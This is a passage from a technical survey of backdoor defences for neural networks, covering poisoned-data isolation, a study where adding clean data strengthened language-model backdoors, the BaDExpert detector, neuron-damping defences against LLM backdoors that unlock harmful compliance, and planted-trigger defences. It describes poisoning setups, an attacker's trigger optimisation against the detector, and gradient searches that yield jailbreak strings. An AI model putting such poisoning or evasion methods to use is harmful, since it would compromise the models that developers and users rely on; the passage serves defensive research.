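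A list of suspected examples can miss poisoned ones, so that the network keeps learning the backdoor from them, or include clean ones, whose correct labels the network then loses or unlearns. Recall, the share of all poisoned examples that are on the list, measures the first error, and precision, the share of the list that is poisoned, measures the second. Anti-Backdoor Learning has low recall by design. Cluster Segregation Concealment had a precision of at least 98.2% in ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and a recall of at least 94.2% in nine of them. Recall was 84.6% in the tenth, Adap-Blend, which was designed to stop poisoned examples from forming a separate cluster.

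The harm from poisoned images missing from the list depends on how the developer uses the list. If they discard the listed images and retrain, the list has to contain nearly all the poisoned images. Li and colleagues tried this with a list of 10,000 images, twice as many as the attacker had poisoned, and the ASR was still 11.21%. Giving the listed images the extra label works even when the list misses more of the poison. If the attacker poisons 5,000 images with Adap-Blend and the list contains 84.6% of them, the last layer is trained on about 4,230 triggered images with the extra label and 770 with the target label. These images all have similar features, so the layer learns to assign them the more common label, which is the extra one. The measured ASR for Adap-Blend was 0.00%.

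Unlearning still works if the isolation step misses some poisoned examples, but not if it misses too many. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 after Anti-Backdoor Learning, isolating 1% of the data in every case.

| Poisoning rate | Patch | Blended | Input-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.01% | 8.58% | 13.36% |
| 10% | 3.04% | 16.23% | 18.46% |
| 50% | 4.98% | 27.28% | 25.74% |
| 70% | 5.02% | 62.28% | 69.36% |

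At a poisoning rate of 70%, the missed images have a total weight of about 0.70 in the unlearning loss, compared with 0.09 at 10%, so they counteract the unlearning much more strongly. A developer is unlikely to use a dataset that is 70% poisoned, and the method works reasonably well at realistic rates. Shi and colleagues tested theirs at 1%, 5% and 10%, and the average ASR over four attacks never exceeded 0.013%.

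Isolating more images lowers the ASR further but also reduces clean accuracy. If a developer isolates 20% of CIFAR-10 when 10% is poisoned, at least 5,000 of the 10,000 isolated images are clean, and gradient ascent trains the network to misclassify them. Li and colleagues found that isolating less than 5% worked reasonably well against six attacks. When nobody has poisoned the data, every isolated image is clean, and accuracy can drop considerably.

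Unlearning can damage a network even when the list of poisoned examples is precise. Shi and colleagues combined their own list with several removal methods. Against the clean-label attack SIG, where every listed image was poisoned, unlearning reduced clean accuracy to 49.62%, while the extra label kept it at 95.74%. SIG's poisoned airplanes are real airplanes, so raising the loss on them also makes the network worse at recognizing clean airplanes. Losing that class entirely would lower accuracy by only about ten points in a ten-class task. The much larger drop suggests that unbounded gradient ascent damaged the network more widely.

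A developer can also revise the list of isolated examples during training. Chen, Wu and Zhou write in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense* that isolating examples only once often gives poor results, so they refine the isolated set progressively. When Zhu and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 3.44% and clean accuracy was 86.85%.

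### Why adding clean data is no substitute

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to dilute any poisoned examples a list misses can strengthen their effect.

In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned a small MNIST digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that carried a white corner patch and the label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then classified 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7". After they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data, this rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network classified at most 0.3% of the test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7".

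In the first training set, every digit from 0 to 4 had the label "7", so the network could predict the label from the digit's shape and ignore the patch. With the clean images added, the same shapes also appear with other labels, and only the patch still predicts "7". The network applies that rule to every digit, which extends the backdoor to classes the attacker never poisoned. The amount of data was not the cause, because adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead reduced the figure to 6.2%. The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4 in either case.

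Adding clean training data can give a language model a backdoor that did not appear when it was trained on the poisoned data alone. Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael, which produced outputs containing only numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these outputs, never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 sequences written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for as many steps on only the 5,000 poisoned sequences produced no German answers.

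The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, though more weakly. The poisoned examples were answers that cheated on a grading criterion, each paired with a system prompt that asked the model only to pass the grading script. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the training examples were clean answers under a normal prompt, the rate was 15.7% under the grading prompt and stayed at 4.5% under the normal one.

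Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a regression model that has one feature for the task and one for the trigger. With *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*꜀ clean examples, the share of the unwanted trait that the trigger brings out is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

*q* measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constants measure how hard it is for training to link the poisoned behavior to the task (*a*) and to the trigger (*c*). *a* is much smaller because the task is the more prominent feature. With their illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 0.76, while unrelated ones (*q* = 0) leave it at 0.03.

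The model fits the finding that matching data had the strongest effect, but it doesn't explain why a large enough number of poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data. The evidence is also limited to a digit classifier and two small language models, most of them fine-tuned by adjusting only a small set of added weights. Earlier studies found that clean data weakened poison or made no difference, and Clarke and colleagues also found that it weakened poison at very low poisoning rates. In a training set of 30,000 number sequences, the German backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all or none were. A developer who doesn't know the poisoning rate therefore can't tell whether adding clean data will strengthen or weaken a backdoor.

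This matters for isolation because a natural way to check suspected examples is to train a model on them and see whether it misbehaves. A model trained on only the 5,000 number sequences would not have misbehaved, but returning the sequences to a larger clean dataset would have created the backdoor. Clean data without the trigger makes the trigger more informative by contrast, whereas averaging the weights of several models brings in networks that never learned the trigger. In the regression model, examples with the trigger but not the trait do weaken the backdoor, because they act like a larger *c*, and raising *c* to 15,000 in the example above reduces *L* from 0.76 to 0.24. But a developer can't produce such examples without knowing the trigger.

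## Extracting the backdoor from a finished model

Someone who downloads a finished model has no training examples to isolate, but they can copy the model and remove most of the copy's abilities except the backdoor. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *BaDExpert*. They call the damaged copy a backdoor expert because it is much worse at classifying ordinary images but still gives triggered images the target label. The defender runs each input through both models and rejects it if the expert assigns high probability to the original model's answer, since that answer probably comes from the backdoor.

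The method requires the model's weights and a small clean set, which had 2,000 images in the main CIFAR-10 experiments. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, the target label or even whether the model has a backdoor.

### Making the backdoor expert

The defender trains the copy on clean images with deliberately wrong labels. If the *C* classes have the numbers 0 to *C* − 1, each label *y* becomes the next one in the list. In CIFAR-10's usual order, airplanes become "automobile", frogs become "horse" and trucks, the last class, become "airplane". For each batch of images, the weights *θ*_B of the copy *B* change as follows:

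$$\theta_B\leftarrow\theta_B-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_B}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \text{batch}}\left[L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(B(x),\,(y+1)\bmod C\big)\right]$$

Here *L*_CE is the cross-entropy loss and *η* is the learning rate, which was 10⁻⁴ on CIFAR-10. The copy goes through the clean set once, in batches of 128, so 2,000 images give 16 steps. Random wrong labels worked about as well as shifted ones, but Xie and colleagues found it easier to choose stable settings with shifted labels.

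Training on clean images barely changes the neurons that respond only to the trigger, whether the labels are right or wrong. This property often makes fine-tuning fail as a repair, but the method depends on it, because training with wrong labels then mostly alters the parts of the network that process ordinary images.

This works only if the learning rate is low. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, clean accuracy fell by about 50 points and the ASR hardly changed. With 10⁻³, both could fall to nearly zero. An earlier repair method, SEAM, also starts by training on wrong labels, but in its developers' tests both figures dropped. Retraining on correct labels then restored clean accuracy but not the backdoor. Xie and colleagues think the two results differ because of the learning rate.

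A defender can measure the expert's clean accuracy but not its attack success rate. The recommended procedure is to start with a learning rate far below the one used for ordinary fine-tuning and raise it until clean accuracy has clearly dropped but is still better than guessing. The right learning rate varies widely between networks. Xie and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for a pretrained vision transformer and 10⁻² for a 110-layer ResNet.

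### From agreement to a ratio

Let *M* be the original model and *ỹ* its answer for an input *x*. The defender can refuse *x* if *p*_B(*ỹ*|*x*), the probability that the expert gives to *ỹ*, is above a threshold. This works better than refusing every input on which the two models agree. That rule would be enough if the expert had lost all its normal ability and kept the whole backdoor, because the models would then agree on "airplane" for a frog with a trigger patch but disagree on a clean frog. But an expert that has lost 50 points of accuracy still classifies about 44% of clean images correctly, so the defender would refuse nearly half of all ordinary inputs.

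Xie and colleagues add a third model, *M*′, to help with clean images that the expert still recognises. They fine-tune another copy of the original model on the same clean set, with the correct labels and a high initial learning rate of 0.1. Its clean accuracy falls to almost zero in the first epoch or two, then recovers to about 80%. This weakens the backdoor, though it may not remove it. Although 80% would be poor for a deployed model, *M*′ only helps to check inputs, and users still get the original model's answers.

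The detector combines the two copies in a ratio and refuses the input if the ratio is at or below a threshold *α*:

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{M'}(\tilde y\mid x)}{p_B(\tilde y\mid x)}\le\alpha$$

Suppose the original model classifies a clean image of a frog as "frog". *M*′ gives that label a probability of 85% and the expert gives it 10%, so the ratio is 8.5. When the image has a trigger patch, the original model classifies it as "airplane". *M*′ gives that label 5% and the expert gives it 98%, so the ratio is about 0.05. Any threshold between the two ratios would accept the clean image and refuse the triggered one.

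Xie and colleagues justify the ratio with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which concerns choosing between two explanations of the same data. By this lemma, for any given false-alarm rate, no test catches more true cases than one that puts a threshold on the ratio of the data's likelihoods under the two explanations. Here, the two explanations are that the model's answer is an ordinary label for the picture and that the backdoor produced it. The argument assumes that both copies are calibrated, meaning that the confidences of *M*′ match the true probabilities for clean inputs, and the expert's confidences match them for triggered inputs.

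That assumption is doubtful, especially for the expert, since nothing in 16 steps of training on wrong labels makes its probabilities accurate. The lemma also covers only the evidence in the label. It ignores how likely the picture itself would be among clean or triggered inputs. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee calibration, and their experiments use a modified score based on the confidences they observed:

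$$s'(x)=\min\left\{\frac{p_{M'}}{\gamma\,p_B},\ \frac{1-p_B}{\max(\gamma-p_{M'},\,10^{-8})}\right\},\qquad \gamma=0.5$$

The second term helps when fine-tuning has removed only part of the backdoor. For example, if *M*′ still gives "airplane" a probability of 40% for the patched frog and the expert gives it 99.9%, the plain ratio is 0.40, but the modified score is 0.01. But if *M*′ gives "airplane" 60%, the modified score rises to 1.2, and the defender would probably accept the image.

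In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector refused 1% of clean inputs. They suggest that defenders calculate scores for their clean set and choose the value that 1% of the images fall below. If these images were also used to train both copies, this threshold will probably be too high. *M*′ was trained on the images with their correct labels and the expert was trained on them with wrong ones, so the images' scores will tend to be higher than those of new clean images. The detector would then refuse more than 1% of new clean inputs. Defenders could avoid this by setting aside some clean images for choosing the threshold.

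### Results on images

Researchers often measure detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve shows the share of triggered inputs that a detector catches at each false-alarm rate. The area under it equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

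Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, BaDExpert's average AUROC was 99.0%, compared with 83.5% for SCALE-UP, the best of the four rival detectors. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, BaDExpert reduced the average ASR from 97.2% to 5.1% and clean accuracy from 93.2% to 92.3%. Clean accuracy fell by about one point because each refused clean image counts as an error. NAD, which repairs the model itself, had a similar average ASR of 6.7% but lost 7.2 points of clean accuracy.

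The table shows six of the attacks. The invisible attack, like the input-specific one, gives each image its own trigger.

| Attack | ASR without defence | AUROC | ASR at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| SIG | 82.7% | 99.8% | 1.6% |
| WaNet | 93.7% | 99.7% | 2.0% |
| Blended | 91.9% | 99.2% | 11.4% |
| Input-specific | 99.1% | 99.1% | 16.3% |
| Invisible | 99.9% | 96.1% | 1.1% |

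A high AUROC does not guarantee a low ASR. The input-specific attack had an AUROC of 99.1% but succeeded on about one in six triggered images, while the invisible attack had a lower AUROC and almost always failed. AUROC summarises the whole curve, but the ASR in the table depends only on the point where the detector refuses 1% of clean inputs, so small changes near that point can change the ASR a lot. Over three runs of the blended attack, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for AUROC and 6.5 points for ASR. The two measures also come from different test images, because Xie and colleagues added noise to the images for the AUROC.

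Most of the attacks that poisoned the training data used a poisoning rate of only 0.3%, or 150 images, which is a useful addition to tests at the customary 10%. For the blended attack, the AUROC was at least 98.9% at every rate from 0.1% to 10%. In three of the 12 attacks, the attacker altered a finished model. One of these replaced part of the network with a small subnetwork that recognised the trigger, and BaDExpert reduced its ASR from 99.9% to 0.4%.

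On ImageNet, the clean set had about 6,000 images, 0.5% of the training set's size. In a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on poisoned data, the ASR fell from 100.0% to 0.0% for a patch trigger and from 92.2% to 4.9% for a blended trigger. In vision transformers that the attacker had fine-tuned, it fell from 99.5% to 0.0% for the patch and from 93.2% to 0.2% for the blended trigger. Clean accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points in every case. These tests are broader than usual, since Abad and colleagues found that only about 20% of papers on backdoor defences used the full ImageNet dataset.

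### What each copy contributes

Against the blended attack, the expert alone had an AUROC of 96.8% and the clean-fine-tuned copy alone had 96.4%. Together they reached 99.2%. Combining them probably helps because they make different mistakes. The expert still recognises some clean images with high confidence, but these are likely to be easy images on which the fine-tuned copy is also confident, so the ratio stays high enough to accept them.

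The expert needs less clean data than the fine-tuned copy. With fewer than 1,000 clean images, the copy's AUROC fell below 90%, while the expert's stayed near 95% over the range tested. Against the blended attack, the combined detector had an AUROC of 95.1% with 400 images, 91.2% with 200 and 72.9% with 100. With 100 images, it did worse than SCALE-UP, which had 79.8%. Against the patch attack, it reached 99.9% with 100 images.

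Xie and colleagues also replaced the fine-tuned copy with models that other defences had repaired. Fine-pruning, which removes inactive neurons, failed as a repair against most of the attacks. The fine-pruned model's output alone detected triggered inputs with an average AUROC of 58.6%, and adding the expert raised this to 96.3%. The NAD-repaired model's output alone reached 97.0%, and the expert raised this to 98.8%. The expert therefore helped most when the repair was poor. However, the combination of fine-pruning and the expert still failed on the input-specific attack, with an AUROC of only 66.6%.

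The fine-tuned copy can also compensate for a bad expert. When Xie and colleagues raised the expert's learning rate to 10⁻³, at which it can lose the backdoor as well, the AUROC for the blended attack was still 95.2%, presumably mostly because of the fine-tuned copy. The detector therefore tolerates a badly chosen learning rate better than the paper's description of the expert suggests.

### Attackers who know about the expert

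Xie and colleagues' method had an AUROC of at least 95.5% on four attacks that entangle the backdoor with normal ability, even though destroying that ability would be expected to destroy the backdoor too. The AUROC was 97.5% for TaCT, whose trigger works on only one class, and 99.6% and 99.2% for Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, which use weaker triggers in training. It was 95.5% for an all-to-all attack, in which the label depends on the true class. One possible reason is that the expert keeps enough of its normal ability for the backdoor to work. The fine-tuned copy also doesn't require the backdoor to be separable from normal ability.

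They also tested natural backdoors, which networks learn from unpoisoned data. On CIFAR-10, training on mislabelled data reduced the network's clean accuracy from 94.2% to 44.8% but lowered the natural trigger's success rate only from 99.2% to 95.3%. The AUROC was 92.3%, lower than for any planted backdoor in the main tests.

Weakening the trigger at test time had mixed results for the attacker. Reducing the opacity of the blended trigger from 20% to 15% lowered the ASR without a defence from 90.6% to 51.6%. However, more triggered images got past the detector, and the ASR with the defence rose from 11.4% to 18.5%. At 10% opacity, the trigger rarely worked even without a defence.

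An attacker can do much better by designing a new trigger against the expert. They build their own expert from the backdoored model and then search for a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

$$\min_{\Delta,m}\ L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(M(x^*),t\big)+\lambda_1\,p_B(t\mid x^*)+\lambda_2|m|,\qquad x^*=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$$

The first term makes the original model output the target label *t*, the second lowers the expert's confidence in that label, and the third keeps the trigger small. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The attack worked about as well on the defender's expert as on the attacker's own. Triggers designed against Zhu and colleagues' trap failed partly because the defender trained a network from new random weights. Here the attacker and the defender start from the same finished model, so their experts are similar.

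Starting from a model with the patch backdoor, this attack lowered the AUROC to an average of 87.0% across eight combinations of *λ*₁ and *λ*₂. The AUROC was at least 99.8% in the four combinations with *λ*₁ = 1, and between 57.2% and 93.3% in the four with *λ*₁ = 10. An attacker would pick the best combination, which had an AUROC of 57.2% and an ASR of 94.5% before the defence. Its mask was equivalent to 60 fully replaced pixels, compared with 9 for the original patch. This makes the trigger easier to see, but it still covers only 6% of the picture.

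The results were worse for a model with the blended backdoor. The average AUROC was 57.6%, and the lowest was 36.4%, which means triggered images usually looked less suspicious than clean ones. The new trigger may no longer use the planted backdoor, since a search like this can also find patterns that exploit a network's ordinary weaknesses. That would explain why an expert in the backdoor doesn't respond to it.

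Even an AUROC of 87.0% means poor detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Let *r* be the share of triggered inputs that the detector catches at that rate. The ROC curve can't fall as the false-alarm rate rises, so the area under it is at least 0.99*r*, and *r* is at most 0.870/0.99, or 88%. The detector therefore misses at least 12% of triggered inputs, and could miss many more. If the scores of clean and triggered inputs followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 23%. Against the attacker's best combination, it would catch at most 58%, and about 2% under the bell-curve assumption. The bell-curve estimates are rough. For the invisible attack in the table, they would predict a much higher ASR than the measured 1.1%.

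The entangled attacks also look less harmless by this measure. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the all-to-all attack's AUROC of 95.5% would mean nearly half of the triggered inputs get through. Xie and colleagues give only the AUROC for this attack, so its actual ASR at 1% false alarms is unknown.

A different kind of attack could target the fine-tuned copy. Choudhary and colleagues hid a backdoor in a model's final layers, and fine-tuning weakened it only inconsistently. BaDExpert might therefore have to rely mostly on the expert to detect it. Three detectors based on reconstructing the trigger could not reliably distinguish the model from a clean one, but BaDExpert might do better because it does not reconstruct triggers.

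### Refusing inputs instead of repairing the model

BaDExpert leaves the backdoor working in the deployed model and protects the system only by refusing suspicious inputs. Anyone who copies the model without the detector gets the backdoor too. The defender also has to run three networks on every input instead of one. As with the extra label for triggered images, an attacker can still use the trigger to stop the system from giving a useful answer.

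A detector also has to withstand repeated attempts. If 16.3% of triggered images get through, as in the input-specific attack, an attacker who tries four different pictures has about an even chance of getting at least one through, assuming the outcomes are independent. The defender could respond by blocking users whose inputs are often refused.

If attacks are rare, most refused inputs will be harmless. Suppose 100 in a million inputs carry a trigger. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs will refuse 95 triggered inputs and about 10,000 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the refused inputs carry a trigger. Having a person review them all may therefore be expensive.

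*Kill it with FIRE* (2026) uses directions in the model's internal representation to correct predictions for inputs that a detector has flagged, instead of refusing those inputs. The method still recovered the true labels well when 10% or 20% of the flagged inputs were clean. In the example above, 99% of the flagged inputs would be clean, which is a much harder condition.

*IDEA* (2026) shows that detectors can perform badly when false alarms must be rare. It tested several on AI agents that operate computer screens, with thresholds chosen for 1% false alarms. SCALE-UP's score takes only a few distinct values, and the threshold ended up at the highest one, so the detector never raised an alarm. STRIP, which checks how stable a prediction is when other images are laid over the input, caught 93.7% of the steps with a patch trigger but at most 16.9% with any other kind. A simple agreement rule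 would have the same problem as SCALE-UP, but BaDExpert avoids it because its ratio is continuous.

### Later tests of extraction

*Expose Before You Defend* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined extraction more closely than BaDExpert did. It compared mislabelled training with three other ways of extracting a backdoor from a CIFAR-10 network. Each method's score was its average ASR minus its average clean accuracy, divided by its average ASR. Mislabelled training averaged 0.76 over ten attacks, the score a model would get with an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 24%. The paper's own method, clean unlearning, scored 0.92. It uses gradient ascent to raise the loss on 500 correctly labelled images until the model does little better than guessing.

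Mislabelled training and clean unlearning gave similar results when Li and colleagues used the extracted models for detection. STRIP's average AUROC rose from 53.9% with the original model to 87.9% with mislabelled training and 90.9% with clean unlearning. The difference was much larger when they fine-tuned the network on correct labels to repair it. The average ASR was then 38.3% without extraction, 33.5% after mislabelled training and 6.9% after clean unlearning. This suggests that a model that is good for detecting the backdoor is not necessarily a good starting point for removing it. The experiment was not an exact test of BaDExpert, though, because Li and colleagues used random wrong labels and their own settings, and did not combine the expert with a fine-tuned copy.

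*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) examined a related method called confusion training, which developers use to find poisoned training examples. The developer trains a network on the suspect data and mislabelled clean images at the same time, so that the network learns mainly the backdoor. The paper found that this clearly separated poisoned from clean examples when the developer trained the whole network, but not when they trained only a three-layer classification head on a frozen pretrained network. This doesn't contradict BaDExpert's results, because BaDExpert trains the whole copy, but extraction may fail for a defender who can adjust only the last layers.

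Comparisons with newer detectors are incomplete. *IBD-PSC* (2024) checks whether predictions stay the same when the defender scales the model's parameters, and its tests compared it with STRIP, TeCo and SCALE-UP. *TED++* (2025) describes IBD-PSC and TED as the most effective defences of this kind. Neither comparison shows whether IBD-PSC or TED is better than BaDExpert, which also outperformed STRIP and SCALE-UP.

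### Language models

Clean unlearning has been less successful on text. Li and colleagues combined it with the removal of suspicious neurons and tested the combination on BERT classifiers against six attacks. The average ASR was between 17.0% and 24.1% on four datasets, compared with 1.4% for the same combination on CIFAR-10. Some of the remaining ASR is probably ordinary classification error, which is often high for text triggers.

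BaDExpert's label shift has no obvious equivalent for a model that writes whole answers, because there is no short list of classes to shift through. CleanGen, a detector for such models, resembles the other half of the ratio. It compares the suspect model with a clean reference model and looks for words or word fragments to which the suspect model gives a much higher probability than the reference does. *SpecGuard* (2026) tested CleanGen on a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters and found an AUROC between 93.5% and 98.9% for four backdoors. CleanGen requires running a second model on every query, and the defender has to find a reference model that doesn't share the backdoor. *SpecGuard*'s own detector scored a similar 92.9% to 97.4% without the extra model.

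These scores may not carry over to determined attackers. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) points out that standard benchmarks mostly contain backdoors planted with typical training settings, while a real attacker would look for settings that evade detection.

Other methods extract the backdoor as a change in the weights and then remove it, so the deployed model doesn't need a detector. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) fine-tunes a backdoored model on triggered examples, measures how the weights move and subtracts that movement from the original weights. The simplest version requires examples with the true trigger. *Plato's Form* (2026) instead builds a prototype of a backdoor from pairs of clean and backdoored models, finds the layers of a suspect model that match it and suppresses the matching components. On two language models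 trained to follow instructions, it balanced removing backdoors and keeping normal ability better than six other defences did.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes a way to weaken an unknown backdoor without searching for it. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains the model to answer normally when that trigger appears. Removing the known backdoor can also weaken the unknown one, because different triggers for the same task can cause very similar changes inside a language model. This similarity was found between backdoors within one task, so the defender has to guess what the attacker's backdoor does.

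## Finding and removing the neurons that carry the backdoor

A defender who receives a finished model can search it for the neurons that carry the backdoor and weaken or remove them, even though it is too late to set a trap. The method in *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) targets neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. The defender stops when clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount, such as four points, and then fine-tunes the network on clean data.

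Pruning alone reduced the ASR from 99% to 0% for a face-recognition backdoor, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% for road signs, where any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. Adding fine-tuning lowered the ASR to 2% for spoken digits and 29% for road signs. The ASR dropped sharply only after the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons.

Dormancy is an unreliable sign of a backdoor neuron. Liu and colleagues designed an attack against their own pruning step. The attacker prunes a clean network, trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then restores the pruned ones as decoys. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first. In the face-recognition network, the backdoor stopped working only after clean accuracy fell below 23%. The full method, which fine-tunes the network after pruning, still reduced the ASR to zero for face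 and speech recognition, because clean inputs activate the neurons that carry this backdoor and fine-tuning therefore changes their weights.

Later attacks survived fine-tuning too. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a vision transformer backdoor that depends on two neurons, both among the most active in their layers on clean images. Fine-pruning removed 644 other neurons, but the ASR stayed above 92%. A backdoor may survive pruning even if the attacker doesn't choose which neurons carry it. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested clean-label backdoors in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Pruning lowered clean accuracy by four points but had no consistent effect on the ASR. The paper attributes this to the network learning the trigger with neurons it already used for clean examples.

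### Comparing activity with and without a trigger

A defender could find the relevant neurons more directly by comparing the network's activity with and without the trigger, if they had the trigger. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, search for a substitute. Their method, DeCNIP, is for language models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests. Li and colleagues found that the trigger makes a model's internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one. DeCNIP uses this in four steps:

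1. The defender puts three tokens, initially "!!!", in front of harmful requests. They use gradients to swap tokens until the model's output resembles its output for harmless requests. If the resulting string makes the model comply often enough, it becomes a substitute trigger.
2. They run harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a substitute trigger through the model. For each neuron in the feed-forward part of each layer, they record the mean activation *b* with the trigger and the mean *a* without it, giving harmless and harmful requests equal weight.
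3. They flag neurons whose activation rises sharply or changes sign.
4. They multiply the flagged neurons' weights by a damping factor *α*, usually 0.1.

The rules in the third step are

$$\text{rise: } a>0,\quad b-a>\eta,\quad \frac{b-a}{a}>\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{sign change: } ab<0,\quad |b-a|>\eta$$

For Llama-2, *η* was 1 and *λ* was 0.25. A neuron that goes from 2.0 to 3.5 meets the first rule, but one that goes from 8.0 to 9.5 does not, because the rise is only 19%. In each feed-forward block, the method applies only the first rule to the gate matrix, since an activation function follows it, and both rules to the other two weight matrices.

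Li and colleagues tested four attacks, two that edit weights directly and two that fine-tune the model on poisoned examples. DeCNIP flagged between 0.04% and 0.13% of the neurons. The table gives averages over the four attacks, measured with the attackers' real triggers on 712 harmful requests that the defender had not used. The HumanEval figures show the share of programming problems that the model solved at the first attempt.

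| Model | ASR before | ASR after | HumanEval before | HumanEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.36% | 10.45% | 11.28% | 10.74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.08% | 0.18% | 48.99% | 47.58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.01% | 0.27% | 45.92% | 43.04% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.92% | 1.46% | 74.76% | 73.36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.55% | 0.24% | 80.80% | 79.16% |

DeCNIP reduced the mean attack success rate (ASR) from 65.18% to 2.52%, and from 56.53% to 7.33% on the much larger Llama-2-70B. The best of seven rival defences, fine-tuning on safety examples, left a mean ASR of 22.61%. Fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 1.22% on Qwen2.5, but the model then solved only 0.43% of the programming problems. DeCNIP's largest losses were in conversation, where Llama-3.1's MT-Bench score dropped from 7.89 to 7.24 out of ten.

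In their tests of DeCNIP, Li and colleagues accepted a substitute trigger once it reached 90% of the original trigger's attack success rate, which a real defender would not know. DeCNIP also leaves the damped neurons in place, so later fine-tuning could strengthen the backdoor again.

It is also unclear whether the search finds the backdoor itself. Most of the substitutes were garbled strings unrelated to the real triggers. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried similar gradient searches on backdoored language models and never recovered the planted trigger. The searches instead produced general jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's refusals without the trigger. DeCNIP did stop the real triggers, but this may be partly because poisoning had weakened the models' refusals in general and damping restored them. Hughes and colleagues observed that poisoned models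 can become broadly easy to jailbreak. In Li and colleagues' preliminary tests, the fragment "Bad" from the trigger "BadMagic" made Llama-2 comply with 34% of harmful requests, compared with 70% for the whole trigger.

If this explanation is right, DeCNIP is still useful against such attacks, but its results are little evidence about backdoors with other aims. For example, some of the models in *ToxScreen* write negatively about a particular person, so the defender has no refused requests with which to start the search.

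### Gathering unknown backdoors around known ones

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) avoid the search by planting their own backdoors. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* uses a similar idea, but Lin and colleagues also add a loss that draws the planted backdoors together inside the model.

In the first stage, the defender fine-tunes the suspect model on clean examples and on examples with two known triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". Both triggers lead to the neutral answer "What can I say". Write *h*ᵢ for the model's final-layer representation of input *i*, *I*₁ and *I*₂ for the inputs with each trigger, and *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ for the mean representations of those two groups. The additional loss is

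$$L_{\mathrm{cluster}}=\sum_{j=1}^{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in I_j}\|h_i-\mu_k\|^2$$

This pulls every input with a known trigger towards both means, so the two groups merge. Lin and colleagues found that inputs with the attacker's unknown trigger end up in the same region. They attribute this to overwriting, in which the new training is strong enough that the attacker's trigger also starts to produce "What can I say". In the second stage, the defender fine-tunes the model to answer correctly when the known triggers appear. If the attacker's trigger now works through the same parameters, this also corrects the model's answers to inputs that contain it.

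An experiment on attention heads, the components that move information between words, supports this explanation. Lin and colleagues disabled the heads in Qwen2.5-7B's most important layers one at a time. Disabling one head reduced the ASR of the attacker's trigger by 40% on average before the first stage and by 94% after it. The most important layer also changed from layer 18 to layer 4, the layer the planted backdoors used.

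The main tests used film-review sentences and three triggers: a word, a phrase and a long passage. The average ASR fell from 95.60% to 5.88% on Mistral-7B, from 94.98% to 2.92% on Llama-3-8B and from 99.33% to 4.42% on Qwen2.5-7B. Average clean accuracy rose slightly on all three. Fine-tuning on clean examples alone left the ASR at 41.47%, 90.29% and 89.58% respectively, so the planted backdoors evidently contribute more than the extra training does.

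In these tests the attacker's backdoor only made the model begin its answers with "Aha". The method also worked on backdoors that produced harmful answers or came from direct weight edits, leaving an ASR of at most 8.25%. It did worse against syntactic paraphrases on Llama-3, leaving an ASR of 23.07%. The known triggers were fixed phrases, so a backdoor that responds to sentence structure may merge with them less completely.

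### Keeping participants apart in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train one model without sharing their data. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends the changes to a server, which averages them. A malicious client can plant a backdoor through its data, which nobody else can inspect.

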